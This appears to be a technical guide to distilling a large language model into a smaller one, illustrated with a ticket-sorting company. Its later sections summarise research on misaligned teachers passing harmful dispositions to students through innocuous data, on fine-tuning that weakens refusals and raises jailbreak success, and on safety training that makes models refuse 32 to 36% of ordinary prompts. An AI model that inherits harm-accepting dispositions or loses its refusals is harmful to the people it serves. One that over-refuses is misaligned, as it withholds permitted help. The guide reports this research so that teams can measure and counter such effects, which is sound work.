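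This makes it harder to choose training data. The examples a student gets wrong are the most useful if it is missing a rule, but the most harmful if it is missing a fact. To find out which is missing, the company can give the untrained student the fact and ask again. If the student answers correctly once the prompt includes the Kestrel 3's warranty terms, it lacked a fact. The company should then put the terms in the prompt for both training and production, so that the student learns to read them instead of guessing. If the company can't supply them, it should change the target answer to a question or an admission that the student doesn't know. Booking.com's description writer has an advantage here because its prompt contains the details of each property.

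Suppose the student sorts support tickets, and a customer writes only "It's still not right". The team that finally handled the ticket had more information than the message contained, because somebody had asked the customer for it. If the company labels the ticket with that team instead of the correct label, "ask", it trains the student to guess a category when it doesn't have enough information.

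## Training the smaller model on its own attempts, scored by the larger one

Off-policy distillation gives a student no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher wrote all of its training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher scores every token, and the student learns from the scores.

### Why small errors grow in long answers

Suppose a student goes wrong at one token in 1,000, and everything from its first mistake onward is useless. A 100-token answer then contains about 5 useless tokens on average, and a 200-token answer about 19, nearly four times as many. If the student recovered immediately after each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

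Song and Zheng trace the remedy to DAgger, a method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011 for training a program to copy an expert's decisions. If the learner makes mistakes at a rate ε in situations the expert encounters, its total error over T steps can grow as fast as ε × T². DAgger lets the learner act, then asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reached. This slows the growth in error if the expert can recover from those situations and the learner can learn from the advice, and both conditions matter for language models.

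Thinking Machines compares the options to learning chess. Training on the teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a complete attempt according to its outcome, is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves.

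### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The KL divergence between two probability distributions depends on which one comes first. With q(v) for the teacher's probability of token v and s(v) for the student's,

forward KL = Σ q(v) × ln( q(v) / s(v) )

reverse KL = Σ s(v) × ln( s(v) / q(v) )

Suppose a ticket could plausibly belong to three categories, and two students give them different probabilities.

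| | repairs | refunds | shipping | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | | |
| Student A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Student B | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

For student A, the three terms of the forward value are 0.392 − 0.046 − 0.090, and those of the reverse value are −0.224 + 0.055 + 0.538. The last figure comes from "shipping", which student A gives 30% and the teacher only 5%. Reverse KL penalizes a student for giving weight to something that is unlikely under the teacher's distribution. Student B's forward value comes mostly from "refunds", which the teacher gives 25% and student B only 3%. Forward KL penalizes a student for giving too little weight to something that is possible under the teacher's distribution. So student A is closer to the teacher by the forward measure, and student B is closer by the reverse one.

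The choice between forward and reverse KL matters most when the student is too small to copy the teacher's whole distribution. *MiniLLM*, a 2023 paper by Gu, Dong and colleagues, argues that forward KL then makes the student spread its probability over text the teacher would almost never write, while reverse KL makes it concentrate on the teacher's main choices. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) calls these behaviours mode-covering and mode-seeking. Gu and colleagues add that forward KL works well for classification, because it has only a few possible answers.

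Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers already minimises forward KL, so the ticket company has little reason to change it. Reverse KL could do harm, because Student B is nearly certain about a ticket on which the teacher is quite uncertain, and its confidence would be a poor guide to which tickets to pass to the larger model.

The direction of the KL divergence and the source of the training text are separate choices, although people often change both together. Song and Zheng describe lookup-table experiments by Tang and Yang that varied them independently. Forward KL transferred facts better whichever model wrote the text. Training on student-written text made correct multi-step answers more likely with either KL direction.

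### One round of training

A round starts with a batch of prompts. The student writes an answer to each, and software records the probability it gave to every token it chose. The teacher then reads the prompt and the student's answer, and calculates the probability it would have given to each of those tokens. The teacher writes nothing, so it needs only one forward pass for the whole answer. The score of a token y is

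score = ln q(y) − ln s(y)

The score is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does, and negative if it finds it less likely. The training step then reduces

loss = − Σ score × ln s(y)

with the scores held fixed, which makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The student, slightly changed, writes new answers, and the next round begins.

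Student A from the table would write "repairs" in 40% of its attempts and score +0.56 each time. It would write "refunds" in 30% and score −0.18, and "shipping" in 30% and score −1.79. The average score, −0.37, is the negative of the reverse KL, so raising the average score lowers the reverse KL.

Thinking Machines shows the teacher's scores for a student's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice cubes melt, but the student, which had 4 billion weights, treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher most heavily penalized the tokens that started each wrong line of reasoning. It gave the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer followed from what the student had already written. Reinforcement learning would have shown only that the whole attempt failed.

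A negative score doesn't identify a better token, though. According to Song and Zheng, the update raises the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. A good token with a very low probability therefore rises very little. This is why Thinking Machines first fine-tunes the student on the teacher's text, which can make new tokens likely, and then uses on-policy distillation.

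### From MiniLLM to Qwen3

Gu and colleagues trained students of 120 million to 7 billion weights on about 12,500 human-written instructions. In their method, a token's score also includes the scores of all the tokens after it, so an early token scores lower if it leads to poor ones later. With this scoring, repeated phrases could score well, and the formula favoured short or even empty answers. The researchers fixed these problems by drawing each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities, and by averaging the later scores over the answer's length. The resulting students did better than conventionally distilled ones on all five test sets of instructions.

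Generalized knowledge distillation, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, is simpler. It compares the two models' next-token probabilities at each position separately. The developer chooses what share of the text the student writes and how to measure the difference between the probabilities.

Most later systems also score each token separately. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is attractive for long answers. The worst-case variance, or noise, in the training signal grows with the square of the answer's length if each token gets only its own score, and with the fourth power if it also gets the scores of all later tokens. The simpler method introduces some bias because it ignores how a choice affects later text.

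The method became popular because of a result in the technical report on Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. Thinking Machines reproduces the figures for the 8-billion-weight student.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

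A GPU hour is one hour on one graphics processor. At $3 per GPU hour, the reinforcement learning would cost about $54,000 and the distillation $5,400. Song and Zheng point out that these hours don't include making the teacher, which matters mainly to a company that has to train its own because it can't download a suitable one.

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment in October 2025, starting with the student that had already reached 60% on AIME 2024 through off-policy training. About 150 rounds of on-policy distillation, with 77,000 prompts and four attempts at each, raised the score to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that this took 9 times less compute than reaching 70% with more off-policy data, or 30 times less if the teacher still has to write the solutions.

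Thinking Machines didn't run the off-policy side of that comparison. It extended the trend in its earlier scores to 2 million problems and calls the result an optimistic estimate for off-policy training, so the real saving could be larger. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain is about three problems. The teacher was also the same size as the student. Thinking Machines counted the compute of a 32-billion-weight teacher, but it used the finished 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, which worked slightly better, to teach the unfinished base version. The experiment shows that on-policy distillation can transfer good training with little compute, but not how well a small model can learn from a much larger one.

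On-policy distillation can also work with few inputs, since the student's attempts at the same input differ. In another of Thinking Machines' experiments, the student made 5,120 attempts at a single math problem about a limit, and its AIME score came close to the teacher's. In the main experiment, a small LoRA adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after off-policy training, but by only 6% after on-policy distillation.

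### When a better teacher teaches nothing

A teacher with higher test scores doesn't always produce a better student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that distillation succeeded only when the teacher and student had compatible ways of working through a problem and the teacher had learned something that the student's own training didn't cover.

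To test compatibility, they gave a base model with 1.7 billion weights two teachers of similar ability, each with 4 billion weights. One was the finished version of Qwen3. The other was the base version trained further with reinforcement learning, so it probably reasoned more like the student. This second teacher scored slightly lower on the tests but produced the better student.

Li and colleagues measured compatibility by listing each model's 16 most likely next tokens at every position in the student's text and counting how many appeared on both lists. The better-matched teacher had a higher overlap with the student from the start. In a successful run with another pair of models, the overlap rose from about 72% to over 91%, while in failed runs it hardly changed.

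To test the second condition, they used as the student a 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Training it with a 7-billion-weight teacher from the same training process produced no measurable improvement. They also made a teacher by giving the 1.5-billion model further reinforcement learning. Training the student with this teacher closed more than 80% of the gap between the two, although the teacher scored slightly lower than the 7-billion model.

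Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement, using the 7-billion-parameter model to teach the small model that had improved through reinforcement learning. The teacher's test scores were slightly higher than the student's, but the student lost nearly everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. Using an earlier version of the student as the teacher lowered the student's scores to the same level. The two teachers apparently reasoned in much the same way, and the student copied their reasoning whether or not it helped.

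A larger model from the student's own family is easy to use as a teacher but may have nothing new to offer. Its prompt can give it an advantage, for example by including a long manual that is left out of the student's prompt. The teacher then uses the manual to score the student's answers. Song and Zheng report that a method of this kind, on-policy context distillation, beat its off-policy counterpart in most of the configurations tested. Putting raw records of past attempts in the teacher's prompt lowered maths scores, while lessons drawn from those records helped.

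Li and colleagues offer two remedies when the teacher and student reason too differently. One is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's text before on-policy distillation. A 1.7-billion-parameter student first trained on 200,000 of the teacher's answers did better throughout distillation than one that skipped this step. The first student also received much more training, so the order of the stages may not explain the whole gain.

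The other remedy is to use prompts like those in the teacher's own training. Keeping the same maths problems but rewording the instructions to match the teacher's usual format raised scores on all three tests. Using problems from the teacher's training set also helped, but it made the student's answers less varied, so Li and colleagues suggest mixing in other problems. They experimented only with mathematics, and they say it is an open question whether the same conditions hold for code or open-ended writing.

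Harder practice problems can also help, but Song and Zheng report that the advantage shrinks substantially when the training answers are cut off at matching lengths. Part of the benefit therefore comes from training on longer answers.

The teacher may contribute less to some gains than it seems to. Song and Zheng describe a 2026 study by Ding and Zhang that trained only on the 20% of the student's tokens with the lowest probabilities and matched ordinary on-policy distillation. Replacing the teacher's scores on those tokens with a fixed negative number worked about as well, so the whole gain came from discouraging the student's unlikely choices. The finding applies to one version of the method, but a team can run the same control before it uses a large teacher.

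### When the teacher's scores stop helping

A teacher can give a bad answer a good score because it scores each token based on the tokens before it. Fu and colleagues show a student repeating the same text in a loop. The teacher gave the repeated tokens high probabilities, since after several repetitions another one is the most likely continuation, so training does nothing to discourage the loop.

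Li and colleagues measured how this problem grows with length by cutting off the student's long answers at several points and letting the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the gap was only 2 points. Limiting training answers to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens worked best. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable late in the run. The instability began in the last tokens of each answer and spread to earlier ones.

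Shorter practice answers also take less compute. Song and Zheng report on a method that starts with short pieces of an answer and lengthens them during training. Training took 53 hours on eight graphics processors instead of 148 hours, and accuracy stayed within half a point. With a weaker student, very short pieces lowered scores outside the subject it had trained on.

Differences in special tokens cause another problem. Many reasoning models start their working with a special marker, which two models may split into different pieces. If the student writes its own version of the first piece, the teacher gives it a very low probability, even though both versions serve the same purpose. Fu and colleagues measured the effect by training a 7-billion-weight student with a teacher of the same size built from that student. The figures are average scores on five maths tests.

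| Model or training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 28.2 |
| On-policy distillation, scoring only the student's token | 36.4 |
| The same, ignoring special tokens | 40.7 |
| Comparing the teacher's most likely tokens | 41.7 |
| Teacher | 56.0 |

The last training method in the table, their own proposal, compares the two models' probabilities for the teacher's most likely tokens at each position. It also keeps the student from choosing very unlikely tokens while it writes. It gained 5.3 points over the standard method, but just ignoring the special tokens gained 4.3. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that scoring one sampled token worked about as well as comparing the 4, 16 or 64 most likely ones. A team should fix the token mismatch before trying anything more elaborate. Even the best student in the table closed only about half the gap to a teacher of its own size.

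### Tasks with many steps

An agent's mistakes affect more than its text, because its actions change the situation it faces next. If a support agent opens the wrong customer's account, every later step concerns the wrong person, and the teacher has to score decisions in a situation it would not have got into itself.

Several groups have tried to keep the student in situations where the teacher's advice is useful. TCOD lets the student control short stretches of a task at first and then lengthens them, or replays the start of a successful attempt and lets the student finish it. FTB lets the teacher step in where the two models disagree strongly, and keeps the teacher's suggestion only if the student's next steps go better. TurnOPD decides how long each attempt should run and which steps should count most.

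*Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (Yi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with its own, which leaves the student's attempts unchanged and gives the teacher more to read. Before training, the teacher tries each practice task 16 times, and software stores the complete records, including the failures. After the student finishes an attempt, the software looks for records of teacher attempts that passed through the same situations. The teacher reads the student's whole attempt with at most one successful record and one failed one, then scores the student's original tokens.

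This works partly because a teacher that usually fails at a task may still succeed occasionally. The 32-billion-weight teacher solved 29.6% of simulated science tasks in a single attempt, and 66.8% at least once in 16 attempts. In one of these tasks, the student tried to look inside a closed drawer. With only the ordinary context, the teacher gave the word "look" a probability of 97.7%. That fell to 26.8% when the context also included how the attempt ended and how a successful one had gone.

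| Test | Student's weights | Success with ordinary on-policy distillation | Success with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (science tasks) | 4 billion | 24.7% | 48.8% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in unseen rooms) | 1.7 billion | 53.4% | 85.3% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.8 billion | 29.1% | 37.7% |

With the same teacher, TCOD, FTB and TurnOPD all scored within two points of ordinary on-policy distillation on the 4-billion-parameter student's science tasks. They did better with a teacher already trained with reinforcement learning on these tasks, though on ScienceWorld ordinary distillation gained even more from that teacher. Training such a teacher and then distilling a 1.7-billion-parameter student took 1,217 GPU hours and reached 38.7%, while collecting records and using the new method took 281 GPU hours and reached 46.2%.

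Yi and colleagues tested each trained student four times, but the variation they report doesn't show how much the results would change if they trained the student again. All three tests are simulations, in which software can restart a task, recognize when two attempts reach the same state and check whether the task succeeded. A company's refund system may allow none of this, and building a safe copy could cost more than the training.

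### Hidden probabilities and mismatched tokens

The basic method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Many providers of closed models don't return any probabilities, and those that return them for their own model's answers may not return them for text that a customer supplies.

A team with a closed teacher can have it continue the student's half-finished answers in text, then fine-tune the student on the continuations. Unlike ordinary off-policy data, these examples start from the student's own mistakes. Song and Zheng count this as offline training because the examples go out of date as the student changes.

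GAD and PRISM train another model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and reward the student for answers that look like the teacher's. ROPD compares the two models' answers to the same prompt, derives a list of criteria from the differences, and rewards the student for meeting them. Both approaches give one reward for a whole answer, so they lose the token-by-token detail that makes this kind of training efficient. They can also reward the student for copying the teacher's style without its accuracy.

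A third option is to train a large open model on the closed model's answers and use it to score the student. The company would then have to get permission for that training and fine-tune two models instead of one.

The two models can also split the same words into different tokens. If the student writes "refund" as one token and the teacher would write it as "ref" and "und", the teacher has no single probability to compare with the student's. Methods for mismatched models find stretches of text where both sets of tokens start and end at the same place, and compare the probabilities there. But Song and Zheng cite a test on three pairs of models in which adding scores for longer matched stretches lowered performance compared with using only the tokens the models shared.

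In *EasyOPD*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried four such methods with a 7-billion-weight Qwen teacher and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini as the student. The student had already trained on 10,000 of the teacher's maths and code answers. The methods raised its average score on four tests from 50.2 to between 51.7 and 53.5. These gains are small, and a company would avoid the difficulty by choosing both models from one family.

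The choice also affects which software will work. In July 2026, Sun and colleagues checked four training frameworks, TRL, verl, slime and KDFlow, and all of them supported ordinary on-policy distillation. For models with different tokens, KDFlow had full support, TRL had partial support, and verl and slime had none. EasyOPD, which Sun and colleagues built on top of verl, also supports such models.

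### Whether one production task justifies it

Training the smaller model on its own attempts would change almost nothing for ticket sorting. Each answer is one word based on the customer's message, so the model has no earlier mistakes to recover from. Fine-tuning on the larger model's corrected answers already brought it to 92.5%, slightly above the larger model. At 5,000 tickets a day, another half a point would be worth about $4,600 a year. That pays for about two weeks of an engineer's time, and setting up the training could easily take longer. Checking more labels or adding more off-policy examples is a better use of the money.

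There is more reason to use on-policy distillation when outputs run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, or when the model acts in many steps. Suppose the company wants a small model to investigate disputed charges. The model has to read the account history, work out what the customer owes and explain the result, so an early arithmetic error would carry through to everything after it. Ordinary fine-tuning should still come first, because it is simpler and on-policy distillation usually needs it as a starting point.

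If the fine-tuned student still falls short, the company can run a small test to see whether the teacher's scores are likely to help. It takes 100 of the student's failed answers, cuts each one off shortly after the first mistake, and has the teacher and the student each finish all 100 from there. If the teacher gets 55 right and the student 15, the teacher can often recover from the student's mistakes, and its scores can teach the student to do the same. If they get 20 and 15, the teacher's scores can teach the student little at that point, and more rounds of training probably won't change this. The company should also cut some answers off much later, because the teacher's advantage may have disappeared by then.

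If most failures begin in the first sentence of an answer, the student probably misunderstands the task, and better examples or instructions should help more than scoring its attempts. If failures become much more common as answers get longer, errors are probably building up, and on-policy distillation addresses that directly.

A pilot should compare two students that start from the same fine-tuned model. One continues with on-policy distillation, and the other trains on more of the teacher's text at the same total cost, including engineering time. Without the second student, the company can't tell whether any gain came from the method or only from further training. If a program can check the answers, such as the amount a customer owes, a third student trained by reinforcement learning is worth adding because it needs no teacher.

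The company also needs an open-weight teacher that does the task well, preferably from the same model family as the student, and someone who can run two models together and notice when training becomes unstable. If its best model is closed, it would have to find or train an open substitute that is nearly as good. For a single task with short answers, that is rarely worth the trouble. A company with several long tasks has more reason to do it, since it can reuse the software, and often the teacher, for all of them.

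## What else the smaller model picks up or loses in training

Training a model on one task changes weights it also uses for other tasks. A student can therefore score higher on its task while getting worse at something else, or pick up an unwanted tendency from the teacher. The ticket company's 600 test tickets can't reveal either problem, because they only test how the student handles tickets.

### Forgetting

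Thinking Machines measured forgetting in an assistant trained to know a company's internal documents, a common kind of project. It started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights that already followed instructions well. One test measured knowledge of the documents. The other, IF-eval, checks whether answers obey instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit.

| Training | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
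|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat data were general prompts with answers written by Qwen3-8B, the model being trained. These answers preserved its old behaviour better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. The model scored lower than it originally had on following instructions with every mixture of documents and chat data, and also with chat data alone. People often use LoRA to limit this loss because it restricts how much the weights can change. Here the LoRA version still forgot some of its old behaviour, and it learned less from the documents.

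On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, recovered most of what the student had lost. The student answered general chat prompts, and the original model scored every token. This stage did not use the documents, yet the student's score on them rose from 36% to 41%. Anyone who trains an open-weight student already has the original model to use as a teacher, and it uses the same tokenizer as the student.

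Fine-tuning a model on its own answers can damage it. When Thinking Machines did this with Qwen3-32B, instruction following fell at every learning rate (the size of each training step) large enough to be practical. Sampling noise may explain this. Suppose a model labels a ticket "repairs" 70% of the time and "refunds" 30% of the time. Ten sampled answers split exactly seven to three only about 27% of the time, and any other split pulls the weights slightly away from where they were. The student then no longer quite matches the model that wrote the training answers, so the drift builds up.

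This evidence comes from one model family, at 8 and 32 billion weights. The training documents were a large amount of text quite unlike conversation, so the ticket company's 21,000 short examples should do less harm. But the sorter still has to follow its prompt, because the company plans to put new product names and changing rules there instead of retraining. To test this, the company can rename a category in the prompt, or add a rule that the training data never contained, and run the same 200 tickets through the model before and after training. If the untrained model follows the changed prompt on 188 tickets and the trained one on 140, the company can update the sorter only by training it again. Varying the prompts in the training examples should help, and distilling from the original model is the next thing to try.

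### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from data that never mention them, which they called subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the version published in *Nature*. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to have a favourite animal or tree, had it write only numbers, and trained a student on them. The student then named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, against 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. When the teacher had been trained into harmful behaviour, its student gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

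The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that when both start from the same weights, a training step that brings the student closer to the teacher's numbers also moves its weights toward the teacher's, so the student picks up the fondness for owls.

Filtering fails because no single number reveals the trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) drew random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each one. These kept 40 to 92% of the effect in models with 160 million weights and 5 to 36% in models with a billion, so some of the signal lies in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt. A reader who inspects the data one line at a time would see neither pattern.

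Other researchers have reproduced the effect but disagree about how robust it is. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) ran the number experiment on an open model with 7 billion weights. The student chose "cat" in 91.1% of answers, against 2.9% for a control student and 3.1% for the untrained model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's message. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* replied that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate throughout. With a tuned rate and more data, up to a million examples for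 full fine-tuning, the student acquired the trait every time. The rank objection therefore looks weak, but the reply doesn't test whether the effect depends on the system prompt.

The effect is weaker when the student has a different base model from the teacher, but it can still occur. Tang and colleagues counted the students that named the animal more often than every control student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs did so, with a median gain of 35.3 points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their first training data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. On-policy distillation transferred a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

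*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) comes closest to ordinary distillation. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of an operational goal and one less willing. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that both got right. They then trained students from other model families on these answers, which contained nothing about safety. The table shows how often each student avoided the harmful option in a test that sets business goals against human welfare.

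| Student | Cautious teacher | Harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% |

The two Qwen students scored 56% and 58% on new science questions, so an ordinary task test would have shown little difference between them. The two teachers would have chosen different tokens at about 2% of the positions in the training answers. Leaving those tokens out of the loss cut the gap by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen. A clear gap remained in every pairing after another model rewrote the answers. The effect was weaker when the teachers came from Mistral and, for Granite, nearly absent. The students' refusals of openly harmful requests didn't consistently follow the teacher.

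Paraphrased text can also pass a trait from teacher to student. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model that preferred a particular animal paraphrase unrelated text, then filtered the paraphrases strictly for accuracy. Students' preference for the animal still rose by up to 19 points. It also rose when the text contradicted the preference.

The content of the training data affects how much of a teacher's misalignment the student picks up. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made an 8-billion-weight model misaligned, so that it gave harmful answers to 83.3% of test prompts. They used it to teach a copy of the original model, which gave harmful answers to 6.7% before this training. After fine-tuning on the teacher's filtered answers to general questions, the student gave harmful answers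 to 57.6% of prompts. After fine-tuning on answers to maths problems, the figure was 25.6%, although there were about six times as many examples. With on-policy distillation, the figures were 67.2% for general questions and 24.5% for maths problems. Training with an aligned teacher brought misaligned students back to nearly the original level.

The risk to the ticket sorter is small. In all these experiments the researchers planted a strong trait, and a commercial teacher's tendencies are probably milder. The experiments also used numbers, code, prose or worked solutions, which leave more room for a hidden signal than one-word labels do. With six categories, 21,000 labels can carry at most about 54,000 bits, while 10,000 sequences of ten three-digit numbers can carry about a million.

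This risk is larger for a company that trains a long prompt into a model's weights, because the teacher is then often the student model with extra instructions, which is very close to Cloud and colleagues' design. If the teacher's prompt contains a line such as "discourage refunds where possible", the student may learn that attitude even from answers that never discuss refunds. The company should leave anything it wouldn't want in the student out of that prompt, and be wary of teachers that strangers have modified.

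### Weaker refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but further training on harmless data can partly undo this. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, most of them using only 1,600 training examples. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

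The kind of training data had the largest effect. With LoRA on seven of the models, training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs, typically by 22 points. School mathematics problems weakened them in 3 of 21 runs, all on the same model, and medical exam questions weakened them in none. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. Repeating a run with a different random seed typically changed the compliance rate by 5 points, and by as much as 26.

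This suggests that training on a narrow task is fairly safe, but other results conflict with it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an older model, on the same kind of mathematics problems, and attacks on the resulting model succeeded 66.0% of the time. *DataRx* (2026) varied the training settings and found that task-specific training can weaken safety. A company can't infer the effect on its own model from the type of task, so it has to measure that effect.

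Distillation has the same side effect. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three students of 2 to 3 billion weights on general instructions. They formatted the training text either with each model's chat markers, which separate the user's turn from the model's, or as plain text. For each student, the table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the test that showed the largest loss of safety.

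| Student | Before | After, chat format | After, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

Training on plain text protected two of the three students well, but all three learned less from it than from chat-format training. They scored about 24 on a measure of overlap with reference answers after plain-text training, and 29 to 30 after chat-format training.

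Cao and colleagues also fitted a probe, a simple formula that separates harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal numbers, and applied it unchanged after training. At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions where refusals had weakened, and to 87% where they hadn't. The models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but it had less effect on the start of the answer. This gives some hope that refusals might be easy to restore, though the probe can't show whether the reduced separation causes their loss.

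Training a distilled student to be safer can make it less safe. Tang and Yen took a student that complied with 21% of harmful requests and fine-tuned it on safety examples. Compliance rose to 60%, and accuracy on science questions fell from 54.8% to 41.6%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, cut compliance to 7% with no loss of accuracy.

Mixing safety examples into the task data is the simplest countermeasure, but *DataRx* found that choosing them at random gave very inconsistent protection. Methods in *Unforgotten Safety* that use a store of earlier examples during training kept the attack success rate below 2% and lowered task scores by less than two points. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) proposes two teachers. The original model guides the student on harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model guides it on the task, so that the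 student recovers its refusals without losing the new skill.

Too much safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), safety training left an 8-billion-parameter model refusing 32 to 36% of ordinary prompts. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like attacks cut the refusal rate to 14 to 17%, but raised the success rate of real attacks by three to five percentage points.

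If software restricts the ticket sorter to six category names, it hardly matters whether the model has stopped refusing harmful requests, because it can't write out instructions for robbing a bank. Excessive refusal matters more, because the sorter still has to send a ticket to the safety team when a customer writes that a charger caught fire and that he could strangle whoever designed it. A model that drafts replies to customers can write anything, so it needs tests for both faults.

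### Inherited errors and borrowed confidence

Scattered mistakes by the larger model do less harm than consistent ones. Suppose 200 training tickets are about repair fees, and the larger model wrongly labels 20 of them "billing". If those 20 have nothing in common, 90% of the repair-fee tickets still have the right label, and the smaller model will probably learn it. If they are the only 20 tickets that mention a trade-in, every trade-in example the smaller model trains on has the wrong label.

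The ticket company's filter on its training answers can't catch mistakes that the larger model shared with the final team. The company can look for these by counting how often the smaller and larger models make the same mistake. On the 600 fresh tickets, both models were wrong on 24 before training and on 18 afterwards. Suppose they chose the same wrong category on 9 of the 24, and on 14 of the 18. Both models are now wrong on fewer tickets, but they make the same mistake on more of them, which suggests inherited mistakes or wrong labels. Escalating those 14 tickets to the larger model wouldn't help, because it gives the same answers.

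A student may also amplify small flaws in its teacher. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), attempts to bypass the safety training of the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, succeeded 3.1% of the time, and its students showed notable safety failures. The paper attributes this to amplification, but fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals, so some of the failures may have another cause.

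Gudibande and colleagues saw student models copy a confident tone. A confident tone is different from a high probability, so their result doesn't show how far off a distilled classifier's scores will be.

There are two reasons to expect an error, though. If the training answers include the teacher's confidence scores, the student learns to write "95" on the kinds of tickets where the teacher is right 95% of the time, even if the student is right on only 85% of them. Leaving those scores out and calibrating the student's own afterwards is better. Long training also makes a model give its answers higher probabilities. After five epochs, the ticket company's loss was 0.03 per training ticket, so the student gave the expected category a probability of about e^−0.03, or 97%. It was right on 91.7% of the check tickets. If its probabilities are as high on new tickets as on the training tickets,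 it overstates its accuracy by about five points, and an escalation threshold set before training will pass too few cases to the larger model.

### Checks outside the task

Each of these checks compares the trained student with the same model before training, because a low score may predate the training. The input counts are rough minimums.

| Check | What to run | When it is needed |
|---|---|---|
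| Following new instructions | 200 inputs with a new rule, category name or format in the prompt | If the prompt will ever change |
| Refusing harmful requests | 300 harmful requests | If the model writes free text |
| Refusing harmless ones | 200 harmless messages that sound alarming | Always |
| Disposition | 200 choices between a business goal and a customer's interest | If the model advises people or takes actions |
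| Confidence | Accuracy at each level of confidence, on 1,000 labelled inputs | If confidence decides what to escalate |
| Shared errors | How often student and teacher give the same wrong answer | Whenever a teacher supplied the answers |

The ticket sorter needs all of these checks except the ones for harmful requests and disposition. The confidence and shared-error checks reuse tickets that people have already labelled, so the new work is writing 400 inputs, which would take one person perhaps two days.

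The company should run the checks with the exact prompt the model will use once deployed, because the wolf preference in Nief and colleagues' study nearly disappeared under a different prompt. It should also test the exact checkpoint it plans to release. Refusal results in Cao and colleagues' study varied by up to 26 points with the random seed, so a good score for one training run doesn't guarantee a good score for another.

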